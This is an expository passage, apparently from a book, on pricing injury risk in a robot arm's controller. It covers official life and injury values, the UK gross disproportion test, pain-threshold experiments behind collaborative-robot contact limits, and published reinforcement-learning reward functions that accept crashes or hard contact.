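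Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has looked into running a new survey. HSE's *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health* lists "non-traders", respondents who refuse any exchange of money for risk, among the problems to solve. Some may just dislike the question, but others may hold the strict ordering described in the previous section, in which no amount of money offsets a risk to life. There is no good way to include them in an average in pounds.

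### Wages in risky jobs

The other main method infers the value from pay. If two jobs are alike except that one pays $1,000 more a year and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, workers who take the riskier job are accepting $10 million per expected death. These studies are based on real choices and concern workplace accidents, so they are more relevant to the arm than a survey about roads.

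In practice, no two jobs differ only in risk, so researchers have to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of skill, union membership, location and many other factors. Their estimates depend on how they do this. In an Australian study that the OECD describes, different statistical models of the same workers gave values from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars. Researchers also have to assume that workers know the risks. Workers may underestimate the risks, or they may know their own site better than the researchers, who rely on industry averages.

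The US Department of Transportation bases its value on wage studies. For its 2013 update it found 15 that used a full national count of workplace deaths, and averaged nine of them to get $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It left out two estimates, of $21.7 million and $36.2 million, as implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average by more than a third, to about $12.7 million, though the department may well have been right to exclude them.

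Other studies have found lower values. *How Much Is a Human Life Worth?* (2021), a review of 120 studies, found a median of $8.7 million in labour-market studies and $6.8 million in health studies. An American study of house prices, also described by the OECD, found that a 67-year-old could live somewhere healthier for less than $3,453 and cut their yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000. This implies a value below $3.5 million.

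### Current American and British figures

The current American figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose web page the department updates each year. The department calculates it by adjusting the 2012 average for growth in prices and real incomes. When the figure was $9.6 million, the department told analysts to repeat their calculations using $5.4 million and $13.4 million, a range that indicates how uncertain the figure is.

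For injuries, the department takes a fraction of the value of a life. Researchers estimated how much of a person's remaining healthy life each type of injury destroys, then averaged the results within the levels of a standard medical severity scale. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, still uses these fractions. At $14.2 million they give the following values:

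| Severity | Fraction | Value of preventing one injury |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |

A cost function that uses such a scale can distinguish a bruise from a crushed hand, but it also makes some awkward trade-offs. For example, it counts 334 minor injuries as slightly worse than one death.

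HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a workplace death at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, close to the £2 million weight in the earlier calculations. About £1.69 million of this is the human cost, which is based on what people would pay to reduce the risk. The other £570,000 covers lost output, medical treatment, administration and similar costs.

HSE also works out who bears the cost. Of the £2,264,000, about £2,012,000 falls on the worker who dies, £140,900 on the government and only £111,200 on employers. Employers pay for such things as sick pay, reorganising work, recruitment and insurance premiums, according to HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025), but the human cost does not appear in their accounts.

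### The arm's stopping threshold in pounds

The arm should stop when $p$ exceeds $L/(qW)$, the threshold derived in the previous section. Suppose that this is a heavy, fast arm, and that it would kill a person within its reach half the time, so $q$ = 0.5. The part is still worth £2,000. At the cost to society,

$$p > \frac{2{,}000}{0.5 \times 2{,}264{,}000} \approx 0.18\%$$

and at the employer's cost,

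$$p > \frac{2{,}000}{0.5 \times 111{,}200} \approx 3.6\%$$

The first controller stops when the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 in 570, while the second continues until the chance is about 1 in 28. An engineer who took the cost of a death from the firm's accounts would therefore set it about 20 times too low, and might not notice because every figure in the calculation would be a real expense. HSE warns that the figures for employers alone are not normally suitable for judging whether a safety measure is worthwhile.

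Some firms would lose more than £111,200. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* notes that a major accident can also damage a company's reputation, share price and customer base, and that these risks often influence its safety spending. A firm that counted these losses would set a lower threshold. But they depend largely on publicity, and a death at a small supplier may attract very little.

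For less serious injuries, even the cost to society gives weak protection. The table keeps $q$ at 0.5 but changes what happens to the person:

| Outcome | Cost to society | Arm stops when $p$ exceeds | Cost to employers | Arm stops when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | £2,264,000 | 0.18% | £111,200 | 3.6% |
| Injury with 7 or more days off work | £45,600 | 8.8% | £7,800 | 51% |
| Injury with up to 6 days off work | £1,300 | Never | £150 | Never |

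In the last row, the arm would not stop even if a person were certainly within reach, because a 50% chance of a £1,300 injury has an expected cost of £650, which is less than the part's £2,000 value. In the second row, which uses the employer's cost, the arm stops only when someone is more likely than not to be within reach.

American values are much higher. With a $2,000 part, the arm would stop to avoid a minor injury once $p$ exceeded 9.4 per cent, and to avoid a death once it exceeded about 0.03 per cent. The categories do not match exactly, since one country classifies injuries by medical severity and the other by time off work. Even so, a designer could get very different machines depending on which government's official values they used.

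### The gross disproportion test

British law requires employers to keep spending on safety past the point where costs equal benefits. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The disproportion factor is the ratio of cost to benefit above which regulators accept leaving the measure out.

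Neither the courts nor HSE has set a formula for it. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, now-withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites, used a similar scale, which rose from 1 or 2 for almost negligible risks to at least 10 for risks on the edge of being intolerable.

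HSE's checklist works through a chemical plant that could explode, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year over a life of 25 years. The explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. In 2003 prices, the benefit of removing the risk altogether is:

| Harm | Number × value | Multiplied by 25 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 20 × £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
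| Permanent injuries | 40 × £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injuries | 100 × £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £300 | £15 |
| Total | | £9,283 |

With a factor of 10, which HSE treats as about the maximum here, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor.

The total is surprisingly small for an accident that kills 20 people because, although the harm comes to about £37 million, the chance of an explosion during the plant's life is only 1 in 4,000. The total therefore depends heavily on an estimated frequency that nobody can check by observation. If the true rate were ten times higher, the justified spending would be about £930,000, so an error in the rate could change the total as much as the disproportion factor does.

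HSE's example leaves out discounting, which would affect costs and safety benefits differently. Under the checklist, companies should discount future costs by at least 3.5 per cent a year but future safety benefits by no more than 1.5 per cent. At those rates, £1 of cost 25 years away counts as about 42p and £1 of safety benefit as about 69p. A learned controller with a single discount factor discounts both at the same rate.

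For the arm, a factor of 3 would lower the threshold for a fatal accident from 0.18 to about 0.06 per cent. HSE designed the test for deciding whether to install a safeguard, so it is better suited to deciding whether to add a second scanner. If the scanner would cut the chance of a death by 1 in 10,000 a year for ten years, the benefit would be £2,264, and a factor of 3 would justify spending about £6,800. Under HSE's rules, the firm can count any extra needless stops as a cost of the scanner, but it must also deduct any savings. If better sensing prevented one needless stop a year, it would save £20,000 of parts over the ten years, probably enough to cover the cost of the scanner.

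HSE also does not allow a company to use such an analysis to argue against a legal duty, defend an intolerable risk or excuse evidently poor engineering. The company also cannot use it to avoid established good practice, unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective. For example, if good practice for a robot cell includes an interlocked gate, a well-chosen weight in the controller's cost function does not justify leaving the gate out.

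### Objections to putting a price on injury

The values measure what people would pay to avoid small risks, but a person standing within reach of the arm faces a large one. Little and MacLennan (2026), in *Valuing Global Safety Topic Note #2*, stress that the British value is not the value of an identified person's life. Analysts also cannot simply scale it up for larger risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 would, at the same rate, pay $5 million to remove an even chance of death. Few people have that much, and fewer still would accept $5 million to face such a risk. The US Department of Transportation therefore considers a constant value inappropriate for much larger risks.

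This matters most when stopping is very expensive. With $q$ = 0.5 and a weight of £2,264,000, any loss above £1,132,000 outweighs the risk to a person who is certainly there. If stopping a production line costs £1.5 million, its controller would keep the line running despite a 50% chance of killing that person.

Defenders of pricing can answer that the arm's sensors usually cannot confirm whether anyone is there. Most of the signals are false alarms, and the threshold spreads a small risk over everyone who works near the cell, which is close to what the surveys measure. The price is therefore reasonable for deciding how sensitive the arm should be to weak signals. Using it is much less justified once the sensors have confirmed that a person is within reach, and a designer can cover that case with a constraint that requires a stop whatever the loss.

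Wage studies also assume consent, meaning that workers know about a risk and accept it in return for higher pay. A cleaner who crosses the cell at night may get no extra pay for the danger and may never have heard of $p$. Even an informed worker may have few other jobs to choose from. HSE notes that its human cost does not represent what people would accept in compensation for suffering. But workers face some risk at any threshold, and a published price is easier for them and their unions to dispute than an unexplained sensor setting.

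The gains and losses also go to different people. If the arm continues, the firm keeps a £2,000 part, while the worker bears almost 90 per cent of the cost of a fatal accident. Adding the two together treats the worker's loss as an ordinary expense. Using the cost to society corrects the weight given to injury, and the disproportion factor favours the worker further, but neither compensates the person who is hurt.

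Income makes the unfairness worse, because people with less money can pay less for safety. A survey in Kuwait found values of $18 million to $32 million, two to three times those used in the United States, and attributed the difference mainly to income. A manufacturer that relied on such local values could program identical robot arms to take more risks with people in poorer countries. The US Department of Transportation avoids this problem within the United States by using a single national value regardless of age or income. A manufacturer could also use one value across all its factories, though it would then depart from the local survey results.

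### Ranking life above property without a price

The contrary position is that life outranks property and no price is needed. The best-known official version is in BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry. Its seventh rule requires designers, as far as technically feasible, to program vehicles to accept damage to property or animals in unavoidable dangerous situations if this prevents injury to a person. The ninth rule forbids choosing between victims by age, sex or physical condition, and forbids those who create the risk from sacrificing uninvolved people. The rules are recommendations that do not bind manufacturers, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017).

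The seventh rule would change some of the arm's decisions. It covers personal injury of any severity, so the arm would have to scrap the £2,000 part to spare someone an injury that HSE values at £1,300. Many people would probably agree with that. The rule also removes the absurd result that a controller may knowingly risk a life if the production line is expensive enough.

It helps much less when the arm has only a weak signal that someone is present, because the commission does not say how likely an injury must be before a vehicle has to accept the damage. Elsewhere the commission accepts that some risk is technically unavoidable, and it allows automated driving if this causes less harm overall than human drivers do. That comparison of total risks does not settle whether a 0.1 per cent chance that someone is present should stop a machine.

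The commission was also writing about public roads, where cars have to share space with strangers. A factory can fence off the arm and control who goes inside. It also repeats the same decision thousands of times with the same equipment, so small risks add up and someone still has to decide how small $p$ must be.

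## Experiments on how much contact injures a person

The calculations so far have assumed that the designer already knows $q$, the chance that the arm injures someone within its reach. A controller can calculate how fast the gripper is moving, how much mass is behind it and roughly how hard it would press on whatever it hit, but it cannot sense injury, so researchers have to find out how those quantities affect the body. They have done this by pressing and striking volunteers until it hurt, and by driving robots into crash-test dummies.

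Much of this work supports collaborative robots, arms that work beside people without a fence. In one permitted mode, called power and force limiting, the arm may touch a worker as long as the contact stays below a limit for that part of the body.

### Volunteers and the onset of pain

The University of Mainz tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 40 were metalworkers, for DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* summarises the study. An instrument called an algometer pressed a probe against 29 sites on the body with steadily rising force to find the point at which the pressure became painful, and a film on the probe recorded the peak pressure. Pain began at a median of 15 newtons on the chewing muscle and 58 on the pad of the index finger. (One newton is about the weight of 100 grams.)

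Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the finger pad, the most sensitive tenth felt pain below 35 newtons and the least sensitive tenth only above 102 newtons. Men and metalworkers tolerated more force than others, while age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises, and DGUV concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping healthy people at these sites.

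The Mainz probe pressed slowly, but a moving robot arm can also strike. Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report three studies at Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, that tested impacts as well as clamping. For clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer, who could make the rod spring back with a handheld switch. For impacts, a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg swung into a strapped-down body part slightly faster each time, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds, because people who expect a blow tense their muscles.

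Both devices carried either an aluminium block 14 mm square with rounded edges or a foam pad. The studies produced about 29,000 results from 112 people. These are the median forces at which pain began on the breastbone:

| Contact | Aluminium block | Foam pad |
|---|---|---|
| Slow clamping | 21 N | 59 N |
| Impact | 43 N | 68 N |

A brief contact hurts less than a sustained one, and a broad surface hurts less than a small one at the same force. A limit on force alone would therefore let a narrow edge do too much, so the researchers give each site a pressure limit $\hat p$ as well as a force limit $\hat F$. For a contact area $A$ with even pressure, the permitted force is

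$$F(A) = \min(\hat p A,\ \hat F)$$

For clamping at the breastbone, Behrens and Pliske propose limits of 70 N/cm² on pressure and 90 N on force. An edge with an area of 1 cm² may therefore press with up to 70 N. Above about 1.3 cm², the force limit is the stricter of the two.

### From pain thresholds to body-region limits

ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, lists limits for the same 29 sites. Its pressure limits for clamping come from the Mainz study. Its force limits and its factors for converting a clamping limit into an impact limit come from a literature survey. Fraunhofer IFF (2019) distinguishes these unverified values from those confirmed in tests on volunteers.

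According to Behrens and Pliske, the specification sets each limit at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. In three quarters of the measurements, the volunteer was already in pain by the time the force reached the limit, so a robot that only just complies will slightly hurt most of the people it touches.

Behrens and Pliske applied the same rule to their own data. For clamping pressure, they also repeated the Mainz test on a control group of 11 people:

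| Site | Clamping pressure, Mainz | Clamping pressure, Fraunhofer | Clamping force, Fraunhofer | Impact force, Fraunhofer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N/cm² | 110 N/cm² | 100 N | 130 N |
| Chewing muscle | 110 N/cm² | 30 N/cm² | 50 N | 70 N |
| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² | 90 N | 110 N |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 N/cm² | 40 N/cm² | 60 N | 80 N |
| Palm, dominant hand | 260 N/cm² | 70 N/cm² | 190 N | 480 N |

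The pressures at which pain began differ between the two laboratories by a factor of more than three at some body sites. The forces agree much better, so the disagreement is probably about how to measure pressure. The film on the block left gaps in the measurements at the rounded edges, and both teams filled them with estimates. The Fraunhofer team started a computer simulation to check these estimates but could not afford to finish it, as it explains in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. A South Korean study of 90 men found pressures much closer to Fraunhofer's than to Mainz's.

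Another reason to doubt the Mainz pressures is that they would allow a robot to clamp the breastbone at 120 N/cm², although the Fraunhofer limit for a brief impact there is only 90 N/cm². Behrens and Pliske strongly recommended their own lower values for future standards.

The standard-makers have not adopted them. The revised robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, repeats the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged in its Annex M. It now applies the word "collaborative" only to a complete application, not to a robot by itself. Contact limits may also extend beyond robots, since ISO released a draft report in July 2025 on contact between people and the moving parts of machinery in general.

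### Crash-test dummies and clamped heads

Pain thresholds say little about what happens when a robot malfunctions at full speed. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, drove a 14 kg lightweight arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 metres per second. They rated the blows to the head with the Head Injury Criterion that carmakers use:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,t_2}\ (t_2-t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

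Here $a$ is the acceleration of the head in multiples of gravity, and the maximum is over short time windows during the impact. All the results, including those for the neck and chest, were in the lowest quarter of the carmakers' safest band. The arm then struck a volunteer on the chest at 2.7 metres per second and on the head at 1.5 metres per second, and did not injure them.

Haddadin and colleagues next tested industrial robots weighing up to 2,350 kg on a simplified dummy head. Above a certain mass, extra weight hardly raised the injury score. They compare being hit by a huge robot at 2 metres per second with walking into a wall at that speed. At 3.7 metres per second, the largest robot had an estimated 3.6 per cent chance of causing a serious head injury or worse.

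This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the criterion was meant to identify life-threatening car crashes, not to detect injuries such as a broken cheekbone. In worst-case simulations, a heavy robot moving at between 0.5 and 1 metre per second could break most of the facial and skull bones examined, although the forehead withstood about 2 metres per second. Drop tests with cadaver heads suggest that these simulations are pessimistic, since fractures did not usually occur below 50 joules and a head falling at 2 metres per second has about 10 joules of kinetic energy.

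An impact is much worse when it clamps the head against a wall, and the robot's mass then matters a great deal. The upper jaw breaks at about 660 N. In simulations at 2 metres per second, the lightweight arm pressed on it with 1,200 N and the largest robot with 23,600 N.

A slow arm can also break a clamped jaw. When an arm is almost straight, small turns of its joints produce very large forces at the tip, much as a person can push hardest with nearly straight legs. In the simplest calculation, the lightweight arm could break the jaw when it was within 27 cm of full stretch. Stopping the arm when its joints detected an unexpected load cut this distance to about 2 cm.

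That kind of collision detection works because the force builds slowly. In a fast blow to the head, the force peak lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and even an ideal sensor did not reduce the injury scores because the motors could not slow the arm in time. The controller therefore has to limit the arm's speed before it touches anyone.

### The permitted contact speed

Suppose a robot with effective mass $m_R$ hits a body part with effective mass $m_H$ at a closing speed $v$. Effective mass is how much each one resists acceleration at the point of contact in the direction of the blow. The tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $K$.

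At the moment of greatest compression, the robot and the body part are moving together. The energy that has gone into the spring is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

A spring pressed with force $F$ stores $F^2/2K$. Setting the two equal gives $F = v\sqrt{\mu K}$, which matches the result that Haddadin and colleagues obtain from the equations of motion. The highest speed that respects a force limit is therefore

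$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu K}}$$

For the chest, Behrens and Pliske propose an impact limit of 110 N at the breastbone. When the aluminium block struck there, pain began on average at 51 N, with the tissue pushed in by 10 mm, so the stiffness is roughly 5,100 newtons per metre. The lightweight arm of Haddadin and colleagues had an effective mass of about 4 kg. Taking 40 kg as a rough figure for the torso, $\mu$ is 3.64 kg and

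$$v_{\max} = \frac{110}{\sqrt{3.64 \times 5{,}100}} \approx 0.81 \text{ metres per second}$$

The same calculation for the other robots in their tests gives:

| Robot's weight | Effective mass in the test | Permitted speed at the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | 4 kg | 0.81 m/s |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 0.51 m/s |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 0.25 m/s |

The speed levels off for heavy robots because $\mu$ cannot exceed the torso's mass of 40 kg. The 2006 version of ISO 10218 allowed people to work with a robot if its tip moved no faster than 0.25 metres per second, whatever the robot weighed. Haddadin and colleagues called that rule overly strict and not based on biomechanics. For their largest robot, the pain data give the same limit.

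These speeds are probably too high. A force of 110 N would compress a spring of this stiffness by 22 mm, but in the impact tests the block never sank in more than 18 mm at the breastbone, and soft tissue stiffens as it compresses. The formula also combines a stiffness from the small block with a force limit from the foam pad. If the chest were five times as stiff, the 4 kg arm would have to slow to 0.36 metres per second. An engineer would do better to measure the force on an instrumented dummy chest than to rely on the formula.

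The formula also assumes that the person can recoil. If a worker is trapped against a bench, the motors keep pushing after the first blow and the lower clamping limit applies.

### Speed limits and danger indices in the controller

A controller can use the formula as a hard limit. The arm's effective mass changes with its pose, and the controller can calculate it at every step from

$$\frac{1}{m_R} = u^{\mathsf T} J M^{-1} J^{\mathsf T} u$$

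where $M$ describes how the arm's mass resists turning at each joint, $J$ converts joint speeds into the speed of the point that might hit someone, and $u$ is the direction of movement. The controller then works out $v_{\max}$ and slows the arm if the planned speed is higher. In the terms used earlier, this is a constraint, so no production target can buy a faster movement.

Haddadin and colleagues later built a fuller version, which *On making robots understand safety* (2012) describes. Their motion supervisor uses injury data to set a safe speed based on the effective mass, speed and shape of each part of the robot that might strike someone. Shape matters because a wrench and a foam pad with the same mass and speed do very different damage. *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, a publication list from the Technical University of Munich, includes a 2018 successor, Safety Map, which combines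 impact data with a robot's changing dynamics. It also includes S\*, a 2022 method for planning motions that are both safe and quick.

A controller needs a graded measure of danger if it is to prefer slower speeds even below the limit. Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft developed one such measure in 2007. According to Haddadin and colleagues, it combines the robot's effective mass, the relative speed of robot and person, and the distance between them. A planner that adds such a measure to its cost function will choose a slower path, or one farther from the person, when this adds little time.

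The weight is hard to choose because an index of this kind has no natural unit. When its value doubles, the chance of injury may not double. A designer who makes ten points of danger worth one second of production is implicitly trading safety against output without knowing how much those ten points change the chance of injury.

The pain experiments offer a more meaningful scale. The Fraunhofer team found that a log-logistic curve fitted most of its data best. For a blow of force $F$, the chance that it hurts is then

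$$P(F) = \frac{1}{1+(F_{50}/F)^{\alpha}}$$

where $F_{50}$ is the median threshold. For the foam pad on the breastbone, $F_{50}$ is 68 N, and $\alpha$ has to be about 2.24 for the curve to reach 75 per cent at the third quartile. With the speeds calculated above for the 4 kg arm, this gives:

| Speed | Force on the chest | Chance that the contact hurts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 m/s | 110 N | 75% |
| 0.40 m/s | 55 N | 38% |
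| 0.20 m/s | 27 N | 11% |

A planner could multiply this chance by the probability that someone is in the way and use the result as a penalty, while still enforcing the hard limit. However, the curve passes through only two statistics from 39 measurements on 20 people. It also predicts pain rather than injury, so multiplying it by an official value for an injury would greatly overstate the harm. Estimating the chance of a bruise or fracture would require a different curve, which volunteer tests that stop at the first sign of pain cannot supply.

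### People, tools and contacts outside the tests

The 29 sites do not include the eyes. The Fraunhofer doctors ruled out any test on the neck muscle, because a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions and make a volunteer lose consciousness. The researchers instead estimated the neck muscle's limits by multiplying the values for the chewing muscle by 1.1 in 2019, and those for the temple by 1.2 in the later article. Fraunhofer IFF notes that the rules do not currently allow impacts to the head or neck, so a designer has to keep the robot arm away from them, for example by limiting its reach or maintaining a separation distance.

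The limits also do not cover sharp tools, because they are set for contact with a blunt pad. ISO/TS 15066 forbids sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot, but the task may require a sharp tool. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots, when she presented the specification, asked whether an application is acceptable if the robot limits its own force but is holding a knife.

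The volunteers were healthier than many workforces because doctors excluded anyone with a condition that might cause complications. DGUV warns that the Mainz results do not readily apply to sick people. Neither team proposes a separate limit for pregnant workers, for whom pain may be a particularly poor guide, since the block sank an average of 61 mm into the abdomen before it hurt. The Fraunhofer team also did not test the pectoral muscle on female volunteers, so some of the chest data come only from men.

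The Mainz and Fraunhofer studies also did not test what happens when the same robot arm bumps a worker on the same forearm every few minutes throughout a shift. In the Mainz study, bruises appeared only from the second round of measurements onwards, which suggests that earlier contacts may have made the tissue more vulnerable. The Fraunhofer team left about 5 seconds between impacts and at least 45 seconds between clamping tests, and reported no injuries.

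### Why the standards use pain

The case for using pain is partly practical, because researchers can stop a test as soon as it hurts, whereas an experiment that looked for injuries would have to cause them. The Fraunhofer team argues that data from cadavers and animals are a poor substitute because those tests mostly use lethal forces. Pain is also the lowest measurable threshold above discomfort, so a limit based on it should leave a margin before injury. Nelson Shea described the specification's pain values as conservative. Contact is supposed to result from a mistake or a fault, so a limit that allows slight pain does not mean that workers will feel it all day.

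Demaitre (2016) reported in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* that researchers at Fraunhofer IFF were looking for alternatives to limits set at the onset of pain, which they thought would restrict robots too much. Fraunhofer IFF's *Robots* reports that accident insurers, users and manufacturers agreed that an error or malfunction may cause at most a harmless minor injury, such as slight swelling or a bruise that leaves the skin intact. ISO/TS 15066, by contrast, does not allow even slight injuries.

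Limits derived from tests on strapped-down volunteers may also be too cautious for a hand that is free to move. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) treats these limits as an excellent worst case but calls for separate data on free collisions, and begins with experiments on substitutes for the human hand.

Whether the contact limit is based on pain or injury makes a large difference to output. The Fraunhofer team cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. Permitted speed is proportional to force, so a limit based on bruising would let the 4 kg arm approach a worker's chest at 2.4 metres per second instead of 0.81. However, there is much less evidence for that factor of three than for the pain thresholds. At 2 metres per second, the same arm can also break the jaw of someone whose head is against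 a wall.

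## Studies of cost functions that were specified wrongly

After choosing a weight for injury and learning how hard a robot may touch someone, a designer still has to combine both with terms for speed, output and smooth movement in a cost function. That function has to rank outcomes sensibly in situations that nobody has tried. Published cost functions often fail to do this, even when experienced researchers wrote them. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error using a reward function, which is a cost function with the sign reversed.

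### The crash rate that a reward function accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten in detail, asking the papers' authors for missing information. For the nine with enough information, they calculated the total reward when the car completes its route, when it crashes halfway, and when it stays parked.

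Nearly everyone would prefer a parked car to a certain crash, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven comes from a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.) These are three of the nine:

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
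| Highway driving | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Crossing an intersection with other traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

According to Knox and colleagues, the CARLA reward gives the car 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a complete wreck, so one metre of progress offsets 50,000 wrecks.

The intersection reward is one of the two that ranked the trips correctly. For these two, Knox and colleagues calculated how much crashing the reward function would tolerate. Suppose the car completes its route with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. If $G$ is the total reward for a trip, driving and parking score the same when

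$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{complete}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a crash, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and scores 0.8. A crash halfway scores −10.1, and a car that waits until the 20-second time limit scores −1. This gives

$$p = \frac{-1-(-10.1)}{0.8-(-10.1)} = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.83$$

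The reward function gives driving a higher expected reward than waiting even if the car crashes on one crossing in six, or about once every 110 metres. The stricter of the two reward functions allows a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

The calculations use assumed speeds and route lengths and leave out the discounting that most of the papers used in training. The gaps are so large that better assumptions would probably not close them.

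All three rewards in the table give their highest score for completing the route, so a car that could always avoid crashing would do so. The low penalties for crashing matter when every way of driving carries some risk and the controller has to decide whether to drive at all. The controller of the arm with the ambiguous sensor signal faces a similar decision.

Researchers also have a reason to keep crash penalties low. An untrained controller crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a controller that already drives competently, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. The danger is that a low penalty chosen for early training stays in the finished controller.

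### The same test on collaborative robots

Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to pick small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The arm has to touch the hand, so the reward function cannot simply forbid contact. It gives 500 points for reaching the object and then adds or subtracts points according to the force $F$ on the hand, in newtons. With the weights that the team finally chose, contact scores

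$$500 + 2(50-F)$$

The 50 is the force, in newtons, above which the team expects discomfort. A gentle touch of 10 N scores 580, and the score falls to zero at 300 N.

An arm that stands still scores less than zero, because the reward function subtracts the distance to the hand, in metres, at each of up to 150 steps. If the gripper starts half a metre away, waiting costs 75 points. Leaving out two small terms for smoothness and step size, touching and waiting score the same when

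$$500 + 2(50-F) = -75, \qquad F = 337.5 \text{ N}$$

The reward function gives a higher reward for pressing on the hand than for standing still, at forces up to almost seven times the team's own limit. For comparison, Behrens and Pliske propose limits for the palm of 190 N for clamping and 480 N for a brief impact.

The calculation with probabilities gives a similar result. Suppose each attempt ends either in a 10 N touch, which scores 580, or in a 500 N blow, which scores −400. Trying then beats waiting whenever the chance of a gentle touch exceeds

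$$p = \frac{-75-(-400)}{580-(-400)} \approx 0.33$$

An arm that struck the palm with 500 N on nearly two attempts in three would still score better than one that never moved.

In simulation, the trained arm behaved far better than this, exceeding 50 N in only 0.2 per cent of runs. A gentle touch earns a higher reward than a hard one and was nearly always possible, so the arm rarely had to choose between limiting its force and completing the task. It might have to if someone moved their hand suddenly. On the real robot, the team supplemented the reward with a separate shield that limits the gripper's kinetic energy.

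In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to grasp a cube. Two of the team work for Pilz, which makes industrial safety equipment. The arm earns 5 points for a grasp and loses 5 for a collision with the work cell, and either one ends the run. If waiting scores about zero, a policy that collides once for every grasp scores as well as one that waits. The project's documentation, *sim2real ur gym gazebo*, also lists a "proportional reward for gripping", worth up to 10 points. If a good grasp earns the full 15, a policy can collide three times for every grasp and still score as well as waiting. No person was in the cell, and the team leaves the problem of avoiding people who are moving to future work.

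Two reward functions published in 2026 for robots that move among pedestrians have the same weakness. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for hitting a person. Ignoring small terms for progress and comfort, a robot that hit someone on two trips out of three would average zero. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) gives 4 points per metre of progress and subtracts 20 for a collision with a person. On any route longer than 10 metres, a robot that hits someone halfway scores higher than one that never sets out.

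Designers do not always notice such trade-offs. In *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot loses 200 for a collision and earns at most 50 at a time for staying near its owner. The paper calls the penalty an "absolute safety override" because it is larger than the reward, but the robot can earn the reward repeatedly, and four rewards of 50 cancel a collision.

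### How experts choose the numbers

All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

The researchers then watched 30 people from four American research universities train a simulated agent. More than half were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to train the agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and at each step it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

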